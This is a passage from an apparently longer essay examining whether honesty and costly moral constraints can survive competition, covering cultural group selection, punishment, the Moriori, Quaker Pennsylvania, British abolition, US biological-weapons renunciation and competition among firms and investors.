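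An experiment with people also suggests that ratings need support from checks. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) compares its simulations with a 2011 experiment in which customers could not tell how large a repair they needed. When sellers competed for customers, the rate of undertreatment (a repair too small for the problem) was 73 percent. Letting customers see a seller's past conduct lowered the rate to 64 percent, letting them verify which repair they had received lowered it to 53 percent, and doing both lowered it to 36 percent.

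Each of these institutions makes honesty less of a handicap for a merchant. They work for claims that someone can eventually check, such as whether grain was damp. They can't do much about a government's claim that it has no plans to attack, or a company's promise about what it will do in fifty years, because it may be impossible to check these until it is too late. Honest agents remain at a disadvantage where success depends on such claims. They can sometimes avoid this by dealing mainly in things that others can verify, as a merchant might by selling grain only in open sacks.

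## How did costly moral rules survive competition between human groups?

Long before there were auditors or online ratings, people kept moral rules that went against their own interests, such as sharing food in bad years, standing their ground in battle and leaving their neighbours' cattle alone. One explanation, which anthropologists call cultural group selection, is that groups whose members kept such rules outcompeted other groups, absorbed them or were copied by them. If this process is strong enough, a rule can become more common overall even if it puts the people who follow it at a disadvantage within their group.

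### Behind in each village, ahead overall

Suppose two villages of 100 herders each have a reserve pasture, which lasts through the dry season only if people keep their animals off it beforehand. A herder who does so loses 1 unit of grazing. Every herder gains 10 units in the dry season if everybody keeps off, and proportionately less if only some do. In the eastern village 70 herders follow the rule, and in the western village 30 do.

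The pasture is then worth 7 to everyone in the east, so rule-keepers there get 6 and rule-breakers get 7. In the west, rule-keepers get 2 and rule-breakers get 3. Rule-breakers do better in both villages, so by the replicator rule their share rises in both. But most rule-keepers live in the richer village, so across the two villages rule-keepers average 4.8 and rule-breakers 4.2. The moral rule therefore becomes more common overall if richer herders raise more children or attract more imitators. If the pasture were worth 5 instead of 10, rule-keepers would average 1.9 and rule-breakers 2.1, and the moral rule would become less common overall.

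The result depends on how much the villages differ. Geneticists measure this with a statistic called *F*_ST, the fraction of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups. It is 0 when every group has the same mix of types, and 1 when each group is uniform but the groups differ. For two groups of equal size, where fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ keep a rule and *p̄* is the average,

*F*_ST = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² / (4*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)).

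For the two villages this comes to 0.16. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, trace the condition for a costly rule to spread to the biologist William Hamilton:

*F*_ST > *c*/*b*,

where *c* is what the rule costs a follower and *b* is what each member gains when the whole group keeps it. With an *F*_ST of 0.16, the gain has to be more than 6.25 times the cost. This is the threshold that applied earlier to people who tend to meet their own type, with *F*_ST in place of *r*.

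The villages won't stay this different by themselves. If they swap a tenth of their people every generation and the migrants keep their old habits, the gap of 40 percentage points shrinks to about 4 after ten generations, and *F*_ST falls to about 0.002. The rule then needs a gain more than 500 times its cost.

### Why migration mixes genes more than customs

Genes are in roughly that position. Among 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Congo, the largest genetic *F*_ST was 0.002, according to research cited in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020). But migrants can adopt local customs, even though they can't change their genes. If everyone who moves to the eastern village adopts the majority's customs, the villages can swap people for centuries and keep their different rules.

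Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope*, compared the genetic differences between neighbouring groups with their cultural differences, using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes and beliefs. They concluded that selection between large groups is more plausible for culture than for genes. In Handley and Mathew's review of later measurements, cultural differences are typically about ten times larger than genetic ones. At an *F*_ST of 0.1, a rule's gain needs to be only ten times its cost.

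However, customs often change gradually with distance rather than abruptly at a border, so a survey can find large differences between two places even when there are no distinct groups for selection to act on.

Some rules also put their followers at a disadvantage only while few people follow them. In a game called the Stag Hunt, two hunters who go after a stag together get 5 each, a hunter who goes after one alone gets nothing, and anyone who hunts hares gets 2. Hunting stag is therefore better when the chance that a partner will also hunt stag is above 40 percent. If 30 percent of all people hunt stag, differences between groups amounting to an *F*_ST of about 0.14 raise that chance to 40 percent for a stag hunter. Once more than 40 percent of people hunt stag, hunting stag is better even if the groups do not differ. Keeping promises may work like this, since it is ruinous among cheats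 but often beneficial among people who keep theirs.

### Punishment can uphold almost any rule

Suppose that everyone in the eastern village keeps off the pasture, and that the other villagers would together fine a rule-breaker 3. Breaking the rule saves 1 and loses 3, so a selfish herder obeys, whatever the pasture is worth. If the villagers instead fined anyone who failed to burn a little hay each year, selfish herders would burn their hay just as reliably.

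*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) showed that punishment can sustain costly rules in general if people also punish those who fail to punish. A rule can then persist whether it helps the group, has no effect or harms everyone, so the survival of a costly rule is not evidence that it is useful.

Punishment itself needs explaining, because punishers benefit the whole group and cooperators who leave the punishing to others can exploit them (Henrich and Boyd 2001). Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, found that this disadvantage shrinks when most people keep the rule. If helping to fine a rule-breaker takes 0.2 units of effort, a punisher loses 6 in a village with 30 rule-breakers but only 0.2 in a village with one. He loses 1 by staying off the pasture, however many others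 break the rule. A small advantage in competition with other groups may therefore be enough to preserve punishment, even if it could not preserve the rule without punishment.

Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, doubt that even this small advantage is necessary. They argue that punishing can benefit the punisher personally, because the people he punishes treat him better afterwards.

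Punishment changes what groups compete over, wherever the motive to punish comes from. In a village that enforces a rule, a herder who follows it is at no disadvantage to his neighbours, because breaking it would leave him worse off. Different villages can then keep different rules for a long time, and the better rules can spread without anyone falling behind their neighbours by following them.

### How quickly groups replace one another

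Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated the pace of this process in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995). They collected ethnographers' records of warfare in New Guinea and found that between about 2 and 31 percent of groups died out in a generation. Usually the losers scattered and joined other groups. Soltis and his co-authors concluded that a single useful norm would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread in this way.

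A simple calculation gives similar figures. Suppose that a tenth of the groups without the norm die out in each 25-year generation, that no groups with the norm do, and that all surviving groups are equally likely to replace the lost ones. The norm then takes about 42 generations, or a little over 1,000 years, to spread from 10 percent of groups to 90 percent. If a fifth of the groups without the norm died out each generation, it would take about 500 years. These assumptions are optimistic because groups with the norm also lose wars.

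Norms can also spread without war. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* notes that, besides winning conflicts, a group can spread its norms by growing faster or by being copied by its neighbours. When groups do fight, the winners can take in the losers and teach them their customs. Bownds (2009), describing work by Bell and colleagues, explains that this moves so many people that neighbouring groups stay genetically alike, while the winners' customs replace the losers'. Copying could spread norms much faster than extinction, but a group can copy a rule only if it sees which customs made its neighbour successful.

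### Herders in northern Kenya

If competition between culturally different groups shaped people's norms, people should feel obliged to help those who are culturally similar, including strangers. Handley and Mathew tested this prediction among the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, four peoples who compete for grazing land and water and raid each other's livestock.

Handley and Mathew interviewed 793 people from nine clans. To measure cultural differences, they asked whether people agreed with 49 statements on topics such as crime, family life and raiding. They also described 16 situations in which someone could help or harm a stranger, such as by sharing a well or stealing his animals. Some participants heard that the stranger belonged to the same clan, and others heard that he came from another clan or another ethnic group. Participants judged whether the person who could help or harm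 the stranger had done the right thing.

Between clans of the same people, and between the territorial sections of the Turkana, *F*_ST ranged from 0.002 to 0.058. Between the four peoples it ranged from 0.087 to 0.215. An increase in *F*_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that a participant would approve of cooperating. Differences in norms about raiding predicted approval better than differences in any other kind of norm.

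Cultural group selection predicts this result, but other processes could also produce it. People who marry, trade and share wells with each other may become culturally similar because they cooperate. Geographic distance is also hard to separate from cultural distance, because the two were highly correlated (0.93). Handley and Mathew answer that geographic distance is less correlated with differences in raiding norms (0.63), and that these norms predicted cooperation best. Participants gave opinions about stories, and might act differently at a real well.

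### Competing firms

Firms go out of business much more often than tribes die out. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The origins of human prosociality*, asked whether competition between firms makes workers more trusting. They measured trust with a standard survey question about whether most people can be trusted.

Among 614 American workers, those in more competitive industries trusted people more. The share of trusting workers was about 10 percentage points higher in industries where the 50 largest firms make 30 percent of sales than in those where they make 80 percent. Trusting workers may choose competitive industries, so Francois and colleagues also examined American states that lifted restrictions on banks at different times. More firms then opened and closed. Trust did not change for about three years, then rose by about 1.6 percentage points a year relative to the trend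 elsewhere. In a German survey that followed 6,447 people, workers became more trusting after moving to more competitive industries and less trusting after moving to less competitive ones.

Francois and colleagues then ran an experiment in Paris. Each participant had 10 euros and an anonymous partner, who changed every round. Whatever the two paid into a common pot grew by half, and they split it equally, so each euro a player paid in returned only 75 cents to that player. By the last of 19 rounds, the median payment was well below 1 euro. In another version, a pair received its pot only if it had paid in at least as much as a rival pair. The median payment then stayed above 6 euros for most of the game. Afterwards, 67 percent of these players said people can be trusted, compared with 51 percent in the version without rivals.

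The rivalry in this experiment changed each player's own incentives. If everyone else pays in the full 10 euros, a player who does the same ends up with 15, while one who pays in less gets nothing from the pot. The experiment did not reproduce selection between groups, because no pair copied a more successful one or was eliminated. *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Eckel, Fatas and colleagues, 2016) came closer by removing the lowest-earning groups from the game. Contributions were very high, though the players may just have wanted to avoid elimination.

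Liu, Lin and Xin (2014), in *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, found that people were less trustworthy when they competed with members of their own group than when they competed with other groups. A firm that ranks its salesmen against each other may therefore undo any trustworthiness that competition with other firms encourages. Trust among colleagues also doesn't guarantee that they will treat outsiders morally, since people who commit fraud together need to trust each other too.

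### Strict communes

Some groups compete for members. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler studied 83 communes from the nineteenth-century United States. They counted the sacrifices each commune required of its members, such as giving up alcohol, certain foods, private property or contact with outsiders. Religious communes that required more sacrifices lasted longer, but secular communes showed no such pattern.

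One explanation is that strict rules keep out people who would share the food but leave the work to others. Someone who gives up meat, tobacco and his savings to join is probably sincere. But this doesn't explain why strict rules didn't help secular communes last longer. Even among communes with the same number of requirements, Sosis and Bressler found that religious ones lasted longer. Members may have accepted hardships more readily when they thought God demanded them. Perhaps the most committed founders also wrote the strictest rules and would have held their communes together without them.

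A group can last a long time and still shrink as a share of the population. The population of the United States grew about fourteenfold between 1800 and 1900, so a commune that kept the same number of members throughout the century lost more than nine tenths of its share. The Shakers, who practised celibacy, could grow only by recruiting adults and taking in children. They had several thousand members at their height and now have almost none.

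### Watchful gods

Belief in a god who punishes wrongdoers could help a group enforce its rules when nobody is looking. *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* summarises the "Big Gods" hypothesis, which holds that past cultures with powerful gods who cared about morality would have cooperated more than cultures whose gods were weak or indifferent. Such beliefs could then have helped large societies form and outcompete others.

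Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues challenged the idea that belief in moralising gods helped societies grow in a 2019 *Nature* paper, using records of 414 societies from 30 regions over 10,000 years. They reported that these gods usually appeared after a society had become large and complex, too late to have caused its growth. Critics led by Bret Beheim then found that the study had counted missing data on these beliefs as evidence that people didn't hold them. This affected more than half of the data and determined the conclusion. Societies without writing left little evidence of their beliefs, and writing usually came with complex societies, so moralising gods would seem to appear late even if people had worshipped them for centuries.

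The researchers retracted the article in 2021, then repeated the analysis with revised data and again found that complexity came before moralising gods. The order is still disputed. Settling it would show only whether moralising gods could have helped societies become large. Even if they came later, they might have helped large societies hold together.

### Do people need group selection to be good?

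The psychologist Steven Pinker rejected most of these explanations in his essay *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012). Natural selection in the strict sense works on things that copy themselves many times with random errors. He argued that tribes and religions do not spread like that, because leaders design institutions deliberately and people copy what they think works. He also thought that reputation, reciprocity and care for relatives explain most generosity, and that soldiers often die for their group because somebody forces or deceives them.

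The objection about copying matters little for shares, because a law against bribery still gains share when a king deliberately copies it from a neighbour who is rich. The objection about motives matters more, because people who keep a rule only for their reputation or out of fear may break it when they can do so safely, like the merchant nearing his last deal.

Handley and Mathew argue that self-interest alone can't easily explain the pattern in Kenya. In one Turkana area, raiding causes about half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and elders sometimes try to make peace with other peoples. If norms followed individual interests, a norm against raiding anyone should have obvious appeal. Yet the prevailing norms encourage raids on other peoples and forbid them against nearly a million other Turkana, most of whom a herder will never meet. Handley and Mathew concede that they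 can't tell whether selection between groups produced these norms directly, or whether it shaped human psychology long ago and people made norms to suit it.

### Kind to members, hostile to outsiders

The pattern in Kenya also shows the limit of the mechanism. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles examined that limit with simulations in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007). Simulated people could be altruistic or selfish towards their own group, and tolerant or hostile towards others. Altruists gave up some of their income for the group, and hostile people lost the gains from dealing with outsiders. Under conditions that Choi and Bowles thought likely for early humans, neither altruism nor hostility could survive alone. But hostile altruists made good warriors, and groups with many of them won territory. The populations tended to settle either into frequent war with many hostile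 altruists or into peace among people who were tolerant but selfish.

Choi and Bowles call the combination of altruism within a group and hostility to outsiders parochial altruism. Their simulations show that it could have evolved but don't establish that it did. *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, a separate modelling study, also finds it more plausible that people first learned to work together by fighting other groups than by hunting large game. But different groups need not be enemies. According to *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*, neighbouring bonobo groups tolerate each other despite having different hunting customs.

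Selection between groups therefore favors moral constraints that protect a group's own members over those that protect outsiders. A rule against stealing from fellow Turkana keeps them from fighting each other, and a rule against cowardice, which they enforce with beatings and fines, helps them win. A man who refused on principle to raid anybody would spare the Samburu, but his own people would go without the cattle. His rule would help his group only if the other side also stopped raiding. Nozick's side constraints protect everyone, including strangers and enemies, so this kind of competition supports them least.

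Norms can still come to protect more people. Of the four peoples, the Borana were the most willing to cooperate with outsiders, and Handley and Mathew suggest that Islam, which is influential among them, may have extended their norms beyond their own people. A group's weakness can have a similar effect. The Rendille, who are few and depend on the goodwill of the stronger Samburu, more often approved of cooperating with Samburu strangers than with Rendille from another clan.

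Trade makes outsiders valuable as partners. Beheim and Bell show that large cultural differences can slow the spread of a useful trait when people gain most by dealing with someone unlike themselves, as a smith does with a farmer. Beheim and Bell expect selection to favour generosity towards outsiders where neighbouring peoples mostly exchange goods or help each other through droughts.

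## What happened to states that paid a price for moral restraint?

Competition between groups gives the least support to rules that protect outsiders, but some peoples and governments have kept such rules while their rivals ignored them. The Moriori refused to kill, Pennsylvania's Quaker leaders refused to pay for war, Britain gave up the slave trade, and the United States gave up biological weapons.

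### The Moriori

The Moriori are a Polynesian people of the Chatham Islands, 767 km south-east of mainland New Zealand. After early wars between their tribes, the chief Nunuku-whenua forbade murder and cannibalism, and cursed anyone who disobeyed. Davis and Solomon, in *Te Ara*, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, say that the peace lasted 600 years. They also mention research suggesting that the Moriori arrived only about 1500, in which case the peace lasted at most 335 years before an invasion ended it.

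For most of that time the law put nobody at a disadvantage, because everyone on the islands obeyed it and hardly anyone else could reach them. In the early 1800s, European sealers and whalers began to visit. Some had Māori crewmen, and news of the islands reached the mainland.

In 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on a European ship, weak from the voyage. The Moriori nursed them back to health, and the newcomers then turned on their hosts. A thousand Moriori men met in council. The younger ones wanted to fight, and argued that they outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders answered that they could not break Nunuku's Law, a covenant with their gods, and the council followed the elders.

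The invaders killed about 300 people at first and enslaved hundreds more. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, some from killing, some from despair and many from European diseases. In 1862 only 101 Moriori were left. Richards describes in *Chatham Islands* how the invaders used Moriori slaves to grow potatoes and other vegetables, which they sold to whalers and on the Australian goldfields. In 1870 a court awarded 97.3 percent of the land to Ngāti Mutunga, on the principle that whoever held it in 1840 had the best claim.

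This is the clearest example of people losing nearly everything because they kept an absolute constraint on one occasion. A threshold deontologist would have let the younger men fight. Keeping the law removed whatever chance the Moriori had, but they might have lost even if they had fought. The invaders had guns and recent experience of war, and disease would have killed many Moriori in any case. Mainland tribes that fought also lost land in these decades, and the invaders themselves had left their home in Taranaki under pressure from stronger neighbours.

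For more than a century, the Moriori received nothing to offset their loss. In 2001 a tribunal upheld their claim to be the islands' original people, and in 2020 the government apologised, returned some land and paid 18 million New Zealand dollars.

### Quaker Pennsylvania

William Penn founded Pennsylvania in 1681 as a refuge for religious dissenters, especially his fellow Quakers, who refused to fight. According to the reference publisher ABC-CLIO, the colony's assembly would not supply men or money for colonial wars in the late seventeenth century. Pennsylvania had nothing like an organised militia until 1747, when, as Landers describes in a thesis, private citizens formed a volunteer association to defend Philadelphia.

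The colony could do without an army partly because Penn took care to deal fairly with his neighbours, the Lenape, whom the colonists called Delawares. West Jersey History's *The French And Indian War*, an older and admiring account, reports that he consulted them about land and paid for it twice if necessary. Gwynedd Meeting's *The End of the Holy Experiment* repeats Voltaire's remark that Penn's treaty with them was the only one between Indians and Christians made without an oath and never broken. Fair dealing gave Penn a substitute for force that his moral constraints allowed, but he also had the British Empire behind him.

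William Penn's sons drove harder bargains for land than he had. After a purchase at Albany that the Indians regarded as a fraud, many of them sided with France and raided the frontier. German and Scotch-Irish settlers, who had never shared the Quakers' scruples, suffered most. By then the Quakers were a minority in the colony, according to Teaching American History's *Resolution Regarding Quaker Pacifists*. In 1756 the colonial government declared war on the Delawares and established a militia, and leading Quakers resigned from the assembly. Frontier settlers did most of the fighting. According to Digital Paxton's *Murder on the Frontier*, they thought both the assembly and the Penn family were indifferent to them.

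The Quakers lost control of Pennsylvania because its tolerance had attracted so many other people that a pacifist minority could no longer govern them in wartime, not because the colony was conquered or grew slowly. The Quakers who resigned from government remained pacifists, but the government abandoned pacifism.

Some of the Quakers' reputation survived. They set up a private body, the Friendly Association, to make peace with the Indians. Digital Paxton's *Origins of Discontent* credits it with laying the groundwork for the 1758 Treaty of Easton, in which Pennsylvania promised to respect the autonomy of the Ohio country Indians if they stopped their attacks. More than a century later, according to West Jersey History, President Grant proposed putting Quakers in charge of the nation's Indian affairs.

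### What abolition cost Britain

Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies then grew 55 percent of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed a law to free the slaves in the colonies. Britain also spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave traders.

Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive moral effort by any state in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died, mostly from disease, and that the campaign cost an average of 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries gave 0.23 percent of their income between 1975 and 1996 in aid that recipients could spend outside the donor country.

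| Source of loss | Yearly average, percent of national income |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 |

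These items add up to 1.95 percent, a little more than the stated total. The bigger problem is that about three quarters of the sum is business that British firms lost. This reduced national income by the full amount only if the ships, money and workers then stood idle. For example, a shipowner who earned 10 on every 100 from carrying slaves, and then 8 from carrying cotton, lost 2 on every 100.

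Economists have made this point in a related dispute over whether slavery made Britain rich. *Imperial Measurement*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank, argues that something else would have taken the slave trade's place if it had not existed. Eltis and Engerman (2000), in *The Importance of Slavery and the Slave Trade to Industrializing Britain*, found that sugar growing and the slave trade were not especially large compared with other British industries, and did no more than those industries to stimulate the rest of the economy. If so, abolishing the trade lowered national income by much less than 1.78 percent. Counting the compensation paid to slave owners as a national cost is also doubtful, because many of them lived in Britain and the money merely moved to them from taxpayers.

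It is easier to argue that Britain's naval, diplomatic and legal costs were a real loss. *Britain Slavery and anti slavery* (2021), a briefing by the campaign group History Reclaimed, cites Eltis for the estimate that Britain spent almost as much on suppressing the slave trade between 1816 and 1862 as it had earned in profits from it over the same length of time before 1807.

Even the full estimate is a loss of income, and its effect on growth depends on whether people cut spending or investment. Suppose income would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year, and growth is proportional to investment. If people cut spending and investment by the same proportion, growth falls to about 1.96 percent, and after 60 years this slower growth makes income about 2 percent smaller. If they normally invest a tenth of their income and take the whole loss out of investment, growth falls to 1.64 percent,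 and income is 19 percent smaller after 60 years.

The sugar colonies suffered much more than Britain as a whole. In the 35 years after 1807, British West Indian production fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share of the world's sugar dropped to 15 percent by 1850. In sugar, the constrained producers lost share much as the replicator equation would predict. Britain could absorb the loss because it had many other industries.

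### Why Britain kept paying

Kaufmann and Pape found that religion and party politics at home explained Britain's campaign against the slave trade better than sympathy for foreigners did. The core of the movement was Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who worshipped outside the Church of England. They saw slavery as part of a corruption that also ran through the Church and the aristocracy, and many feared that God would punish the whole nation for it. People who believed this thought the nation's survival depended on keeping the ban, so the lost trade was a minor concern to them.

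After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of voters. Between 1835 and 1857 the two main parties were never more than 16 percentage points apart, so neither could risk offending them. Kaufmann and Pape call the alliance between politicians and abolitionists a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, each side votes for the other's favourite measure. The abolitionists agreed on nothing except slavery and had no other votes to trade, so politicians who wanted their support had to accept their programme. When the government proposed in 1841 to let slave-grown sugar into Britain on equal terms, 33 of its own members of parliament deserted it, and the government fell.

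Strategic motives also played a part. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, points out that victory at Trafalgar had removed the threat of invasion, and that in 1807 Parliament expected the United States to end slave imports and did not want the Americans to take the moral credit. But Britain's slave system was still expanding at the time, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. The reviewer complains that historians haven't explained why so many people then believed it was in decline.

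### Making other countries stop

Britain's ban on the slave trade at first did little for Africans. Slavers changed flags, and ships carried an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850. Spain, Portugal, France, Brazil and the United States all agreed in principle to end the trade, but resisted letting the Royal Navy search their ships. In 1846 Parliament equalised the duties on colonial and foreign sugar. Sugar production then rose in Cuba and Brazil, and slave exports from West Africa climbed to more than 78,000 a year, close to their 1780s peak.

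Britain responded with more force. It began searching Portuguese ships without permission in 1839 and Brazilian ships in 1845, and in 1850 its warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships there. Brazil then enforced its own ban on slave imports. The United States agreed to mutual searches with Britain in 1862, and Cuba banned slave imports in 1867.

Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises research on the patrols by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. At their height, the patrols used more than 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet. They captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but reduced the slave trade modestly at best. The Brazilian law of 1850 had a much larger effect. Gwee and Tan also studied the parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that members supported the patrols mainly because they opposed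 the slave trade on principle. Kaufmann and Pape give party politics more weight, but the two accounts are compatible if committed members provided the votes and Dissenters made it dangerous for governments to oppose the patrols.

Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts, including coercion, with ending about 80 percent of the Atlantic slave trade. Those efforts also put Britain's security at risk. A quarrel over searching French ships helped keep Britain and France apart, and Britain turned to Russia, its main rival, for an alliance. Kaufmann and Pape think this made the tsar bolder and contributed to the Crimean War. The death toll is disputed. The historian Alan Lester describes how newspaper reports raised the figure for one British squadron from 1,587 to 17,000 by adding deaths from disease. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes that liberals should use force sparingly.

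### Giving up germ weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that it would never use them, even in retaliation, and that it would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but does not provide for inspections.

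The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug manufacturer and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Defectors later described the programme to Western governments, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, has said he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too.

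The United States gave up the ability to retaliate with germ weapons, but no state is known to have used them against it since, and its position in the Cold War did not visibly weaken. Nixon's advisers had expected this. Germ weapons are slow and depend on the weather, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Germ weapons are also cheap, so a country with a large nuclear arsenal had good reason to discourage poorer states from acquiring them. The Soviet germ weapons had little value as a threat while Moscow denied having them.

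The American renunciation is therefore weak evidence that restraint is safe. The United States gave up weapons that its own advisers thought nearly useless. The Soviet stocks would have mattered most in a major war, and no such war happened.

### What history leaves out

Historians know about the Moriori partly because some survived to record the dead and petition the governor. A people who kept a similar law and left no survivors might be missing from history, so the known cases probably understate how often restraint ended in destruction. They may also omit many rules that governments dropped after a bad year. Kaufmann and Pape chose British abolition because it was the costliest case they could find, so it can show how much a state is able to bear but not what is typical.

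When a state has mixed motives for following a moral rule, it is hard to tell how much it sacrificed. Denmark decided to abolish its slave trade before Britain did. The reform-minded minister behind the decision owned more slaves than anyone else in Denmark's Caribbean colonies. The trade mattered little to Denmark's economy, its African forts were expensive, and its government expected Britain and France to abolish the trade soon and then put pressure on smaller countries. Denmark may therefore have given up little by acting first.

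States can also be strong before they adopt a moral restraint. Britain was already the leading naval power when it banned the slave trade, so its later success is not evidence that the ban was harmless. Losing 1.8 percent of income matters little to a country that has 30 percent of its income left after feeding and defending itself, but a country with only 5 percent left would lose more than a third of that remainder.

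Even so, each rule lasted while something else supplied the safety or income that it gave up. The Moriori had distance, Pennsylvania had fair dealing and the British Empire, Britain had a varied economy and a strong navy, and the United States had nuclear weapons. The Moriori and Pennsylvania's Quaker government fell when their protection failed, and in both cases it failed quickly. Slow growth ruined none of the four, although Britain lost most of its lead in sugar because of it.

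The cases conflict over whether decent treatment of others is repaid. The Lenape remembered Penn's honesty for generations, but the Moriori nursed people who later enslaved them. The cases also conflict over whether rivals follow a good example. Few of Britain's rivals followed its example until it used force, which pacifists can't do, and the Soviet Union signed the American-backed treaty and then broke it.

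Refusing to compromise left the Moriori defenceless against an enemy who did not care about their vow. But it gave Britain's abolitionists, who were a minority, power over governments, because politicians could not win them over with concessions on other issues.

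## What do firms and investors lose by refusing profitable wrongs?

Unlike Britain after abolition, a firm that gives up a profitable wrong may have only its profit margin to sustain it, and a less scrupulous rival can shrink that margin just by lowering prices. The firm may then lose profit, customers or both. It can survive on a smaller profit for a long time, but losing customers directly reduces its market share.

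### A cheaper rival

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, the economist Andrei Shleifer (2004) puts more of the blame for child labor and bribery on competition than on greed, the usual explanation. He assumes that owners value ethical conduct and will spend more on it when they are richer, as they would on housing. If a rival finds an immoral way to cut costs, prices fall, owners' incomes fall too, and they spend less on ethical conduct.

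Suppose a pair of shoes sells for 100 and costs 90 to make with adult workers or 80 with children. An owner who refuses to hire children earns 10 a pair instead of 20. If a rival who hires children cuts the price to 95, the owner has to match it, and he earns 5 a pair when he could earn 15 with children. His refusal still costs him 10 a pair, but that is now two thirds of what he could earn, up from half. If the price falls to 85, he loses 5 on every pair and must hire children or close.

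At a price of 95, the scrupulous owner has lost half his profit but none of his customers. If he can live on 5 a pair, he can keep his share of the shoe market indefinitely. But if both owners use their profits to build new factories, the rival can expand three times as fast, and the scrupulous owner's share shrinks. If he gives in and employs children, his factory keeps its customers, but one fewer owner follows the rule against child labour. Shleifer's argument is mostly about owners who give in.

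He describes the same pressure elsewhere. Parents who send their children to work can outbid their neighbours for food, so the neighbours send theirs too. An importer who bribes a customs officer to reduce his tariff can undercut one who pays in full. American firms complained of this after their government banned bribes to foreign officials in 1977. Neither the importer nor the officer has any reason to report the bribe. Where senior officials auction government posts, honest candidates can't afford them, because they would never earn back the price. A company that exaggerates its earnings can use its overpriced shares to buy a company that reports honestly.

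Firms that earn rents, which are profits above what they need to stay in business, can more easily afford scruples. If a famous brand lets an owner sell his shoes for 130 a pair, refusing to hire children cuts his profit from 50 to 40 a pair, a loss of only a fifth. Shleifer therefore thinks protests can stop Nike from using child labour but will rarely work on subcontractors with no brand of their own.

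Shleifer doubts that customers will punish bad conduct fast enough to save the firms that avoid it, since most people want cheaper shoes and don't care who makes them. He still expects competition to improve ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and richer societies pay more for ethical conduct and enforce their laws better. Even if he is right, this doesn't help a shoemaker who refuses to hire children and goes bankrupt decades before the country is rich enough to ban child labour. Shleifer notes that for some poor families the alternative to child labour is malnutrition. He relies on examples and reasoning rather than a statistical test.

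### Garages that fail cars

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) tested whether competition encourages misconduct, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 facilities. Drivers want their cars to pass and can choose where to have them tested, but the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in that choice. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

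According to the study, this happens especially where price competition is restricted. If garages can't attract drivers with lower prices, they can do it with lenient inspections. An honest garage then keeps its margin on each test but loses customers. If it fails 10 percent of cars and half of those drivers go elsewhere the next year, it has to replace 5 percent of its customers every year to stay the same size. The study found only a correlation, though, and garages in crowded markets may differ in other ways that explain it.

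*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2022) presents a theoretical model in which intense competition does not crowd out consequentialist ethics, meaning concern for the results of one's acts. This is less surprising given that competition makes customers more willing to switch but also makes each customer less profitable. If a firm attracts ten new customers by lowering its standards and makes a profit of 10 on each, it gains 100. If competition doubles the number of customers who switch but halves the profit on each, the firm still gains 100.

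But they find that intense competition may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profits, so these may need protection. Their main result also concerns firms that weigh outcomes, and a garage owner who simply won't sign a false certificate isn't weighing outcomes.

### Investors who refuse to buy

Investors face a similar choice when a profitable company sells something they think is harmful. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that pension funds, universities and other institutions that answer to the public held fewer stocks in American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. These "sin stocks" returned roughly 3 percentage points more a year than comparable stocks.

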